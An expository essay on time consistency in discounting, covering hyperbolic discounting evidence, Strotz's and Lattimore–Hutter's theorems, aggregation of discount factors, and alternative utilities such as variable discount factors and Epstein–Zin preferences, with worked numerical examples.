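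The hyperbolic discounter with discount function 1/(1 + delay) is time invariant, and more impatient when the earlier reward is immediate. Only 3 of 117 subjects in Halevy's first experiment and 5 of 59 in the second behaved this way. The Nigerian study is less informative about immediate rewards, because its earliest payments came a day after the choice.

In these shares, answers count as equal only if they match exactly. If we also count answers one dollar apart as equal, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48 to 60 per cent in the first experiment and from 42 to 56 per cent in the second. So some of the apparent inconsistency is probably imprecision in the answers.

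Some of this inconsistency also reflects a shortage of cash. Janssens and colleagues looked separately at participants who had little access to credit and had lost more than 80 per cent of their wealth between the two rounds. Of these, 47 per cent had stationary preferences at first but became more impatient when they chose again, compared with 18 per cent of the others. A person who suddenly needs money for food has a good reason to take it sooner, so her answers do not show that she discounts well-being differently.

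Other repeated measurements also count against simple hyperbolic discounting, which predicts that people who change their minds will mostly switch to the smaller, sooner reward as it comes closer. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) reports studies in which switches in either direction were equally likely. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) measures the same individuals repeatedly and finds systematic changes in how they discount, which is evidence against time invariance.

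### Which discount functions allow consistent plans

Strotz proved that exponential weights are the only ones that avoid reversals when weights depend on delay. In his model, a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can revise her plan at any moment. At time τ she maximises the integral of

λ(t − τ)u(C(t), t),

where C(t) is consumption at date t, λ is the weight for a given delay, and u is utility at that date. She always confirms her original plan if and only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k.

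Suppose a person has 110 units of food to eat over days 0, 1 and 2, and her utility each day is the logarithm of what she eats that day. Her best plan gives each day an amount proportional to its weight, because the weighted benefit of one more unit is then the same on every day. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, she plans to eat 60, 30 and 20 units. On day 1 she has 50 units left, and the two remaining days have weights of 1 and 1/2, so she eats 33.3 units instead of the planned 30 and leaves 16.7 for day 2. Her plan changes because day 1 counts 1.5 times as much as day 2 when she plans on day 0, but twice as much once day 1 arrives. To prevent any such change, each weight must be the same fraction of the one before, which makes the weights exponential.

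Strotz's theorem does not determine the whole utility function. Strotz assumes that utility is an integral over time and that λ depends only on delay, and he allows u to vary with the date. A person could therefore give every birthday triple weight and still satisfy his condition. The theorem also does not require k to be less than one.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the assumption that weights depend only on delay. Their agent may use a new list of weights at every age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that it gives at time k to a reward at time t. The agent is time consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

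d(k, t) = α(k)d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

For the agent to be time consistent, each later list of weights must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the original list. This condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes which plan is best. It is also necessary. If a time-consistent agent is indifferent at time 1 between a reward at t1 and another at t2, it must still be indifferent at time k, so the ratio of the two weights must be the same at both times. Applying this to every pair of remaining dates gives the condition.

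| Family of weights | Time consistent? |
|---|---|
| Exponential, γ^t | Yes |
| Hyperbolic in the delay | No |
| Equal weight for the next H steps, then none | No |
| Equal weight until a fixed date, then none | Yes |
| Equal weight for all dates | Yes, if the totals stay finite |
| Any list of weights attached to dates | Yes |

If the discount weights depend only on delay, they must be exponential for plans to be time-consistent, as in Strotz's theorem. The common claim that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind is true only under this restriction.

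An agent that attaches weights to dates can become more patient with age and still be time consistent. If date t has the weight 1/(1 + t)², then on day 0 tomorrow counts a quarter as much as today, and on day 9 it counts 83 per cent as much. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a discount function that combines time consistency with a growing horizon in this way.

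Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step, their agent can collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one, in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If it gives equal weight to the present step and the next one and none to anything later, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would wait twice and collect 3/4.

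Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead, which is the same kind of discounting. Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare there, presumably because rewards in most strategic games do not keep growing in this way. They also prove that small departures from time consistency cause only small losses, as measured by the agent's original weights, so rounding errors in a discount factor do little harm.

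### Time consistency without a discounted sum

A person with any VNM utility can be time consistent if she keeps applying that utility to whole trajectories, including the days that have already passed, and updates her probabilities as she learns. The expected utility of a plan is an average over what she might learn, so the best plan already includes the best response to each possibility. When she learns which one is true, she has no reason to change course. The farmer who needs one dry day and the person with a saturating total can both be time consistent in this way.

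If the decision-maker instead applies the same utility each day to only the days that remain, she ranks possible futures as if the past had not happened. This ranking always matches her original one if and only if her preferences are memoryless.

A parent who wants Ann and Ben to take turns in the front seat may plan to let Ann go first and Ben second. If the parent starts afresh the next morning, ignoring Ann's earlier turn, the new plan again puts Ann first, so the parent does not follow the original plan. An argument from time consistency to memorylessness therefore works for someone who starts afresh, but it gives no reason to start afresh. Pitis's dynamic consistency axiom has the same limitation, because it depends on his separate assumption that history does not matter.

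### Combining different discount factors

Two people who both satisfy every condition for a discounted sum can still form a group that does not. Suppose one has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9, and the group gives their utilities equal weight. The group's weights are the averages of theirs:

| Delay | Impatient member | Patient member | Group | Ratio to the previous group weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
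| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |

No single γ fits, because the ratio keeps rising towards 0.9. If the group starts afresh each day with equal weights, its plans reverse. It prefers 10 today to 14 tomorrow, since 0.7 × 14 = 9.8. If both come a day later, it prefers the 14, since 0.53 × 14 = 7.42 is more than 0.7 × 10 = 7.

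The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv argued in two papers, from 2014 and 2015, that this conflict is general, and that a group whose members discount differently can avoid it only by letting one member decide for everyone. Millner and Heal reply in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that such a group cannot be stationary but can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

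The group can do this by keeping its original weights for each date. The impatient and patient members' utilities are then weighted in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9 on day 1 and 0.25 to 0.81 on day 2. By day 5, the patient member has 95 per cent of the weight. The impatient member may accept this on day 0, when she cares little about day 5. But when day 5 comes, she cares about it as much as she once cared about day 0, and she may well demand an equal say again. Millner and Heal argue that time invariance is often a poor requirement for groups, but they concede that people's choices cannot settle which of the two properties a group should have.

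A lone person who is uncertain about her survival has a good reason for the same shift in weights. In the earlier example with a daily survival chance of either 99 or 81 per cent, surviving ten days raises the chance that the higher figure is right to 88 per cent, so she becomes more patient. She violates stationarity, but she doesn't reverse her original plan, because it allowed for this change. Halevy suggests that a similar risk may explain why some subjects were time consistent but not stationary. Some of them may have doubted at first that he would pay, and become more patient once he proved reliable.

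In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves that a combination of objectives with different discount factors cannot be memoryless. He assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the VNM axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is (Pareto indifference). A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities. The result applies to one person's goals as well as to groups.

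The core of the proof is short. Let D1 and D2 be the differences in utility between two continuations according to the two objectives, and let w1 and w2 be the objectives' weights. Putting a step in front of both continuations multiplies D1 by 0.5 and D2 by 0.9. If the combined utility had a multiplier m of its own, then

m(w1D1 + w2D2) = 0.5w1D1 + 0.9w2D2.

The multiplier m must be 0.5 for continuations that differ only on the first objective and 0.9 for those that differ only on the second. Letting m vary from step to step does not help, because both requirements apply at the same step.

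Pitis illustrates the result with someone who can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Her options have these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

She decides to play today and work from tomorrow. If she decides afresh each morning, she makes the same choice every day and plays for ever, which is the worst plan in the table.

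She can avoid this by remembering how much time has passed and changing the weights accordingly. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she starts work as planned. A program that combines goals this way needs to store only one extra number for each goal.

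Pitis doubts that people or societies should always stick to such a plan, because the first day's weights would then determine what they do on all later days. He suggests letting the influence of old weights fade. In one version of his example, the person spends the first ten days coming to value occasional play. If the old weights fade slowly enough, she plays once, works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this is worth 3.163, close to the maximum of 3.2.

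### Whether inconsistency costs money

The best-known argument for time consistency is that a trader could exploit anyone who lacks it. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter spends money as it arrives and values it in proportion to the amount. She owns a claim to 10 euros on day 5, and a trader owns a claim to 15 euros on day 6. On day 0 she values the trader's claim at 2.14 euros and her own at 1.67, so she pays him 0.40 euros to swap. On day 5 she values the 10 euros at 10 and the 15 euros at 7.50, so she pays him 2 euros to swap back. Each now holds their original claim, but she has paid the trader 2.40 euros. He can repeat this with other pairs of claims.

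A time-consistent person cannot lose money in this way. Each trade she accepts gives her a trajectory she ranks above the one she had. Her ranking is the same every day, so no series of such trades can take her back to where she began with less money. This is true of any time-consistent person, including one with the weights 1/(1 + date), so the argument gives no special support to exponential discounting.

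One reply is that a person with foresight would refuse the first trade. On day 0 she can predict that she will want to exchange the claims back, so she has no reason to pay for something she will not keep. This is an example of what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat the problem as a game and show that an agent that knows its weights will change still has a rational policy.

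Foresight keeps her from losing money, but she still ends up with 10 euros on day 5 instead of the 15 on day 6 that she preferred on day 0. Sometimes foresight makes no difference. In the example with 110 units of food, suppose she knows that she will divide whatever is left in the ratio two to one instead of three to two. With logarithmic utility, her best choice today is still to eat 60 units, and she will still eat more tomorrow than she now wants to.

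If the trader can commit herself not to trade again, paying 0.40 for the later claim leaves her better off by her present standards. Strotz sees commitment in savings clubs and insurance policies with low returns, and in his own decision to receive a nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. Halevy cites studies in which 11 per cent of people took up savings accounts that committed them to stop smoking, and 35 per cent chose pay schemes that committed them to work. Strotz attributes the limited use of commitment to uncertainty. People who do not know what they will need or want are also willing to pay to keep their options open.

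The most serious reply is that changing one's mind need not be a mistake. Suppose a woman plans at twenty to spend her retirement sailing round the world, but at sixty prefers to live near her grandchildren. She may lose money when she sells the boat, but that does not oblige her to go sailing. A trader who profits from her at both ages exploits the difference between her earlier and later preferences, much as he could profit from two people with different tastes.

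This reply is weaker for the hyperbolic discounter. The woman with the boat has come to care about different things, but the hyperbolic discounter reverses her preference only because a date has come closer, and she will do the same with the next pair of rewards. She can foresee the reversal and would pay to prevent it, so she has a reason to change how she discounts or to bind herself, even if no trader ever exploits her.

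It remains unclear which of her rankings should prevail. Strotz compares a person over time to a series of different individuals, and doubts that respect for her choices can tell us whose choices to respect. His practical suggestion is still to trust a person's judgement about how to divide resources between future dates, as long as none of them is close. Her preferences between 1960 and 1970 are less likely to reflect the pull of an immediate reward if she states them a few years before 1960. For a hyperbolic discounter, this favours the plan over the later temptation. It does not settle the case of the woman who has bought a boat, because her later preference has nothing to do with impatience.

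## Choosing a different utility when a condition fails

A person whose preferences violate one of these conditions can usually keep expected utility and change only her utility function, with the right choice depending on which condition failed. She has to give up part of VNM theory only if she wants to weigh infinitely many periods equally or cares when she hears news she cannot use.

### When the past matters

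If past events affect how she ranks futures, she can add a record of them to the description of the present. Each state s becomes a pair (s, b), where b is the record, and the reward may depend on both. For the farmer who needs one dry day, b is a single bit, which is 0 until the first dry day and 1 from then on. His utility is the undiscounted sum

U = r(x0, b0) + r(x1, b1) + r(x2, b2) + ...,

where a dry day earns 1 if b = 0 and nothing if b = 1. Every trajectory keeps the utility it had before, so he still satisfies all four VNM axioms. The cost is twice as many states.

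He doesn't need the bit to plan if he cares only about the hay, but he does if his efforts to dry it cost something. Suppose he has two days, each with a 50 per cent chance of staying dry long enough. Hiring helpers for a day costs him 0.2 and raises that day's chance to 80 per cent, because the work goes faster. His best plan is to work alone on the first day and hire helpers on the second only if the hay is still out, which is worth 0.80. Without the bit, he has to make the same choice on the second day whatever happened on the first. His best plan is then never to hire anyone, which is worth 0.75.

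In reinforcement learning, the designer may have the record when the agent does not, so Bowling and colleagues let the rewards depend on the designer's observations rather than the agent's. The rewards can then be correct even if the agent never observes the bit, but an agent that acts only on its current observation still cannot do better than 0.75 in this example.

The record needs to contain only facts about the past that can change a preference. A parent who wants to even out Ann's and Ben's turns in the front seat over a year can store the difference between their totals, which has at most 731 possible values, instead of the order of all 365 turns. Every VNM utility is memoryless if the record is the whole history, so anyone who makes a utility memoryless by adding facts to the record should say which facts she added and why they matter.

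### When the discount factor varies

If her preferences are memoryless but no single factor fits, she can give each kind of step its own factor:

U = r(x0) + m(x0)r(x1) + m(x0)m(x1)r(x2) + ....

Martha White proposed this for reinforcement learning in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), with a discount factor that depends on the transition from one state to the next. Economists had used the idea much earlier. According to Kochov's *Stationary Cardinal Utility* (2015), Hirofumi Uzawa introduced a special case for consumption without risk, and economists have often applied Epstein's version to small open economies.

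This utility satisfies all the VNM axioms. Suppose a person can either work overtime this week or rest. Overtime has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, because she will be too tired to enjoy much afterwards. Rest has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.9. If the future is worth W, overtime is worth 2 + 0.5W and rest is worth 0.9W, so she should rest if W is above 5. If both options had the same factor, she would always work overtime, because it has the higher reward and leads to the same future.

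This adds little computation. A program that plans by repeatedly updating its estimate of each state's value can use the step's own factor wherever it used γ. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works in finite problems if the factors are fixed and none exceeds some β below one. Each round of updates then multiplies the largest error by at most β, so the estimates converge.

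Wang and colleagues also train a small neural network to assign each state a discount factor between 0.900 and 0.999. They compare the one-step target for a state's value, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, with a total over several steps that uses a separate reference factor. With this method, the learned factors continue to differ between states. Training the network to reduce the gap between the estimate of a state's value and the one-step target fails, because the network can close the gap by lowering the factor, which gives the uncertain estimate for the next state less weight. In one test, this produced nearly the same factor for every state.

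With this method, the average score of a standard learning algorithm rose from 5,371 to 6,908 on a simulated humanoid and from 3,101 to 4,130 on a simulated four-legged robot. The second gain is smaller than the new method's standard deviation across five runs, which was 1,155. Fixing the factor at the average of the learned ones did worse, so the improvement came from varying it. In a four-week trial with about a million users of a delivery company, the new method's coupon recommendations also brought in more orders per user than the standard algorithm's, for almost the same overall discount.

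These results show that variable factors are practical, but they do not show that the factors represent anyone's preferences. Wang and colleagues use the factor mainly to control errors in estimating a long-run total, and they judge the program by that total. Someone who wants the factors to represent her preferences has to infer them from her choices, for example with the gambles used earlier to measure multipliers.

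### When correlation matters

If she ranks sure trajectories by a discounted sum but is averse to correlation, she can maximise the expectation of

U = φ(v(x0) + γv(x1) + γ²v(x2) + ...)

with a concave φ. This satisfies the VNM axioms, but she now has to remember how much she has accumulated. Suppose φ is the square root, there is no discounting, and on the last day she chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2.5. If her total so far is 0, the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble 0.79, so she plays safe. If it is 4, they are worth 2.236 and 2.275, so she gambles.

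*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* develops a general method for such goals. The agent keeps one extra number, its stock c, and updates it after each reward r by

new c = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in present units. If G is the discounted sum of future rewards, the final total after t steps is γ^t(c + G), so the stock is all the agent needs to know about its past rewards. For each combination of state and stock, the method computes the full probability distribution of G rather than only its average, then chooses the action with the highest expected φ.

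With a finite horizon and no discounting, this finds the best policy for any φ. With discounting, φ must also satisfy

φ(γc) = αφ(c) + (1 − α)φ(0)

for some α between 0 and 1. Otherwise, multiplying all totals by γ can change which gamble is better, and an action that looks best by the current stock may not be best for the original goal. The square root meets this condition with α = √γ. The exponential shape of the saturating total does not. For an infinite horizon, the proof also requires a limit on how steep φ can be, which the square root exceeds near zero.

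When φ meets the condition, the agent can turn the problem back into an ordinary discounted sum on the enlarged state. The new discount factor is α, and the new reward is

αφ(new c) − φ(old c) + (1 − α)φ(0).

Suppose φ is the square root and γ is 0.81, so α is 0.9. Let the starting stock be 0 and the period utility be 1 for a good day and 0 for a bad one. A good first day then earns a new reward of 1. A good second day earns 1 after a bad day but only 0.384 after a good one. Two good days are therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.384 = 1.345, which matches the square root of 1 + 0.81. The utility is the discounted sum of the new rewards, but it is still not additive across days because each reward depends on the stock.

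The main difficulty is the number of possible stocks. After ten days that are each good or bad, an undiscounted total has only 11 possible values. With γ = 0.9, all 1,024 histories give different totals, so a program has to round the stock or use a neural network to interpolate. In experiments on small grids, a network trained this way could produce different totals when its starting stock changed. It averaged 6.95 when the target discounted total was 7, and −7.87 when the target was −8. In a test of caution, it sometimes collected nothing, a poor result at any level of caution. Errors in its estimates had made all actions appear equally good, so it acted at random while repeated division by γ increased the magnitude of its negative stock.

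### When the weights follow the calendar

Attaching arbitrary weights to dates is another way to plan consistently without a constant factor. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, combine such weights with aversion to risk in the total:

U = φ(d0v(x0) + d1v(x1) + d2v(x2) + ...),

where the weights d0, d1, d2, ... never increase. The stock is now the weighted total so far divided by the weight of the present date. The agent also keeps track of the date, so φ no longer has to meet the condition with α. If the last date is known, working backwards from it over every combination of state, stock and date finds the best policy. This covers the exponential φ that the stock alone could not handle. VNM still holds, because U is simply another function of trajectories.

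Moghimi and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that can reach one of six targets on a grid, each at a different distance. Most of the targets give one of two rewards with even odds. For a cautious agent, φ is an exponential like that of the saturating total, with a parameter β that measures how cautious it is. These are the best choices:

| Attitude to risk | Weights 0.8^t | Weights 1/(1 + t) |
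|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0 after 4 moves | 40 or 0 after 2 moves |
| Cautious, β = 0.5 | 40 or 10 after 6 moves | 70 or 20 after 10 moves |
| Very cautious, β = 1.5 | 20 for certain after 8 moves | 40 or 30 after 12 moves |

Changing from exponential to hyperbolic weights makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and the cautious agents choose more distant ones. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later, which raises the value of the nearest gamble relative to the next one, and of distant, safer rewards relative to those at a middle distance. We therefore cannot predict how a discount function will affect a choice without knowing the agent's attitude to risk.

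For an infinite horizon, Moghimi and colleagues let the agent follow its true preferences for T steps and then ignore risk and discount by a constant factor below one. If φ has the exponential shape, the loss from switching is at most

βR²D²/8,

where R is the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward, and D is the sum of all weights from T onwards. With β = 1, R = 1 and weights of 0.9^t, the loss is at most 0.18 for a switch after 20 steps and 0.0003 for one after 50. It shrinks quickly because φ is almost straight over the small discounted stakes that remain. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) have an infinite sum, so the agent has to replace their tail with one that falls by a constant factor before it can use this bound.

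Moghimi and colleagues also trained programs with hyperbolic weights on 50 Atari video games. The version that kept its original weights for each date scored higher in 39 games than the version that restarted its weights at every step, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. This is evidence that time consistency improves the performance of a program with hyperbolic weights. Because both versions used the same hyperbolic discounting, the result does not show whether hyperbolic weights are better than exponential ones.

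### When no period should count for less

If the future is certain to end, a person without time preference can use the plain sum of period utilities. Over an infinite horizon that sum is usually infinite, so she needs another way to compare trajectories.

One alternative is to compare long-run averages, where the average is the limit of the total reward over the first n periods divided by n. On trajectories where the limit exists, its expectation is a VNM utility. But a million bad days followed by good days forever then has the same value as good days from the start.

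The overtaking criterion, which economists developed for models of growth, compares running totals instead. In one version, trajectory x is at least as good as y if there is some date N such that

v(x1) + ... + v(xn) ≥ v(y1) + ... + v(yn) for every n from N onwards.

Bowling and colleagues use the same idea to rank policies, with expected totals in place of sure ones. They prefer one policy to another if, from some step on, its expected total is always at least as large. Their totals may include variable discount factors, but when every factor is one, the rule is overtaking applied to expected values. They prove that the rule agrees with average reward whenever the averages differ. If the averages are equal, the policy with the larger bias ranks higher, provided both biases exist. A policy's bias is the limit, as n grows, of its expected total over n steps minus n times its average reward.

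With good days worth 1 and bad days worth 0, the two criteria give these results:

| First trajectory | Second trajectory | Long-run average | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for ever | One bad day, then good for ever | Equal | First is better |
| A million bad days, then good for ever | Good and bad in turn | First is better | First is better |
| GB repeated | BG repeated | Equal | First is better |
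| GBBG repeated | BGGB repeated | Equal | No ranking |

In the last row, the trajectories keep overtaking each other, so running totals don't rank them and completeness fails. The third row shows slight impatience, because the rule ranks the trajectory whose good days come first above the other, even though neither is ever more than one good day ahead.

The running-total rule satisfies the Pareto principle, and it satisfies equal treatment because swapping finitely many days leaves all later totals the same. Basu and Mitra's result therefore implies that no utility function can represent it. Of the four axioms, the rule satisfies transitivity and independence but violates completeness and continuity. Continuity fails in the choice between one bad day followed by good days for ever and a gamble that gives good days from the start with a probability of 99.9 per cent and bad days for ever otherwise.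 After n days the first option has a total of n − 1 and the gamble an expected total of 0.999n, so the gamble is behind from day 1,001 onwards. The gamble eventually falls behind whenever the probability of good days is below one, so the chooser will accept no risk of endless bad days to avoid a single bad day. Bowling and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the four axioms only to lotteries over finite histories and using eventual superiority to compare policies that never end.

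For computation, average reward is the easiest of these criteria. If the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite problem, it can find the best average μ by solving

μ + h(s) = the largest value over actions of [reward + expected h(next state)],

where h measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. There is no factor below one to shrink errors, so repeated updating can be slow or go round in circles.

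There may also be no best plan. Suppose a worker can train without pay for k days and then earn k/(k + 1) a day forever. Another day of training always gives a higher average and eventually a higher total, so it is always better by both criteria, but if she never stops training she earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, her best plan is to train for three days.

### When the timing of news matters

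VNM over trajectories makes the chooser indifferent to when she learns the result of a lottery. David Kreps and Evan Porteus questioned this in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978) with an example. A person receives 5 today, and tomorrow she receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The coin toss can take place today or tomorrow. Either way she has an even chance of the trajectories (5, 10) and (5, 0), so VNM over trajectories gives both versions the same value, which is 9.5 if v is the amount she receives and γ is 0.9.

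Kreps and Porteus instead rank lotteries that record when each uncertainty resolves. They apply the VNM axioms separately to the lotteries that resolve on each date, and work backwards. Suppose the person values a sure 5 today and x tomorrow at 5 + 0.9x, and replaces any gamble with the sure amount whose square root equals the gamble's expected square root.

- If the toss is tomorrow, the gamble between 10 and 0 is worth (½√10)² = 2.5 tomorrow, so the whole is worth 5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 7.25.
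- If the toss is today, she faces a gamble today between 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and 5, which is worth (½√14 + ½√5)² = 8.93.

She prefers the toss today and would give up as much as 1.55 of today's 5 for it, even though she can't act on the news. With an early toss, she adds today's 5 to both results before taking the square root, so the worst result is 5 instead of 0.

Someone else might prefer not to know until tomorrow. Suppose he dislikes uneven consumption, so he values x today and y tomorrow at (√x + 0.9√y)², but he replaces each gamble with its average. He then values a toss tomorrow at 18.05 and a toss today at 15.41.

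### The Epstein–Zin formula

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin turned this approach into a formula that economists could estimate, in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns* (1989). The value at date t is

V_t = [c_t^ρ + γ(E[V_{t+1}^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ),

where c_t is consumption at date t and E is the expectation given what the person knows then. The parameter ρ sets her elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ), and α sets her coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 − α. In the coin example, the first person has ρ = 1 and α = 0.5, and the second has ρ = 0.5 and α = 1.

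Economists use two parameters because discounted power utility requires α = ρ, which makes risk aversion the reciprocal of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. An economist who thinks people have an elasticity of 1.5 then has to give them a risk aversion of 2/3, but models of the stock market often require risk aversion near 10 to explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. The Epstein–Zin formula allows an elasticity of 1.5 and a risk aversion of 10 together. However, whenever α and ρ differ, people care when they receive news, preferring it early if α is below ρ and late if α is above ρ.

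The formula keeps the VNM axioms for lotteries that resolve on the same date. It is convenient for planning because the person can work backwards from one date to the next without tracking a stock of past consumption. Learning from experience is harder. A program that learns an ordinary discounted sum can average its targets over many observed steps. With this formula, the program must estimate the expectation of V^α before raising it to a power, so averaging targets computed from separate observations gives the wrong answer.

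The formula can also rank one option above another that is better however the uncertainty turns out. Take the first person in the coin example, with the toss fixed for tomorrow. One option gives her 9 today, and then 10 or nothing tomorrow. The other gives her nothing today, and then 19 or 9 tomorrow. She values sure trajectories at today's amount plus 0.9 times tomorrow's, so the first option is worth 18 and the second 17.1 if the coin lands heads, and 9 and 8.1 if it lands tails. Yet the formula gives the first option 9 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 11.25 and the second 12.18. The second ranks higher because her caution applies only to tomorrow's amount, and she is less cautious when that amount is large in both cases.

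Kochov notes that only a few versions of the model never lead to such choices. The others also violate stationarity if we postpone what a person consumes without postponing the news about it. Maximizing the expected value of φ of the total never leads to such a choice, because we value each trajectory before averaging.

### Evidence that attitudes to risk and time differ

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger tested whether one utility function can serve for both risk and time in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012). Students divided a budget between a sooner and a later payment at various interest rates. Both payments were certain in one condition, and each had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in another. Discounted expected utility predicts the same division in both conditions, since halving both probabilities halves the value of every division.

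The students tended to put the whole budget on the date with the better return when payment was certain, but divided it more evenly when payment was risky. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people have a direct preference for certainty, and that attitudes to risk and to time are distinct.

The critics mainly argued that students could reduce their risk by splitting the budget, because separate draws determined whether the two payments would arrive. Suppose someone can have 10 soon, 12 later, or 5 soon and 6 later. She doesn't discount, her v is the amount, and her φ is the square root. If payment is certain, she takes the 12. If each payment has an independent 50 per cent chance, the 12 is worth ½√12 = 1.73 and the split is worth ¼(√11 + √6 + √5) = 2.00, so she splits. If one draw decides both payments, the split is worth only ½√11 = 1.66 and she takes the 12 again. Her choices reflect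 an aversion to correlation rather than a special liking for certainty. The Epstein–Zin formula gives the same kind of choice here if she learns both results at once.

Stephen Cheung tested this explanation in a 2015 comment on the paper. When he used a single draw for both payments, the difference between the certain and risky conditions fell by about half. It disappeared when he had people choose from lists of pairs of payments instead of dividing a budget. Diversification therefore explains much of the original result, but not all of it, because a curved φ predicts no difference with a single draw. Cheung's findings weaken the case for treating certainty as something people value in itself. The original result still counts against the discounted sum, because someone who maximises its expectation gains nothing from separate draws.

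### The price of early news

Epstein–Zin preferences can imply that a person would give up some consumption for information she cannot use. Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki calculated how much in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (2014). Using parameter values common in models of share prices, including a risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5, they found that a person would give up about 30 per cent of her consumption, now and for ever, to learn next month how much she will consume at every later date. They considered this implausibly high.

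A simpler case shows where such numbers come from. Let the elasticity be 1 and the risk aversion a, and let consumption grow each year by a random percentage with standard deviation σ, independent of earlier years. The share she would give up to learn everything next year is approximately

1 − exp(−½(a − 1)σ²γ²/(1 − γ²)).

With a = 10, σ = 3 per cent and γ = 0.98, this share is about 9 per cent. It is zero when a = 1, because risk aversion is then the inverse of the elasticity, as in a discounted sum. The share is larger in the models that Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki examined, mainly because changes in the growth rate last for years in those models, so late news keeps adding to the uncertainty about everything that follows.

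Our intuitions about useless news may be unreliable, as a defender of the model can say, since in ordinary life we can nearly always use news to plan. If anything, this strengthens the objection, because if people cannot help thinking of the uses of early news, they should overstate what they would pay for news they can't use, and 30 per cent still seems far too much. Some people would pay to end the anxiety of waiting, and others would pay to keep their hopes alive. The formula ties these motives to how readily a person shifts consumption between dates, although there is no obvious connection between them.

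The objection applies more to these parameter values than to the idea that the timing of news can matter. A person who would pay a little to get the news early can choose α closer to ρ, though this leaves her less freedom to set her risk aversion separately. A person who would pay nothing can use the expectation of φ of the discounted total.
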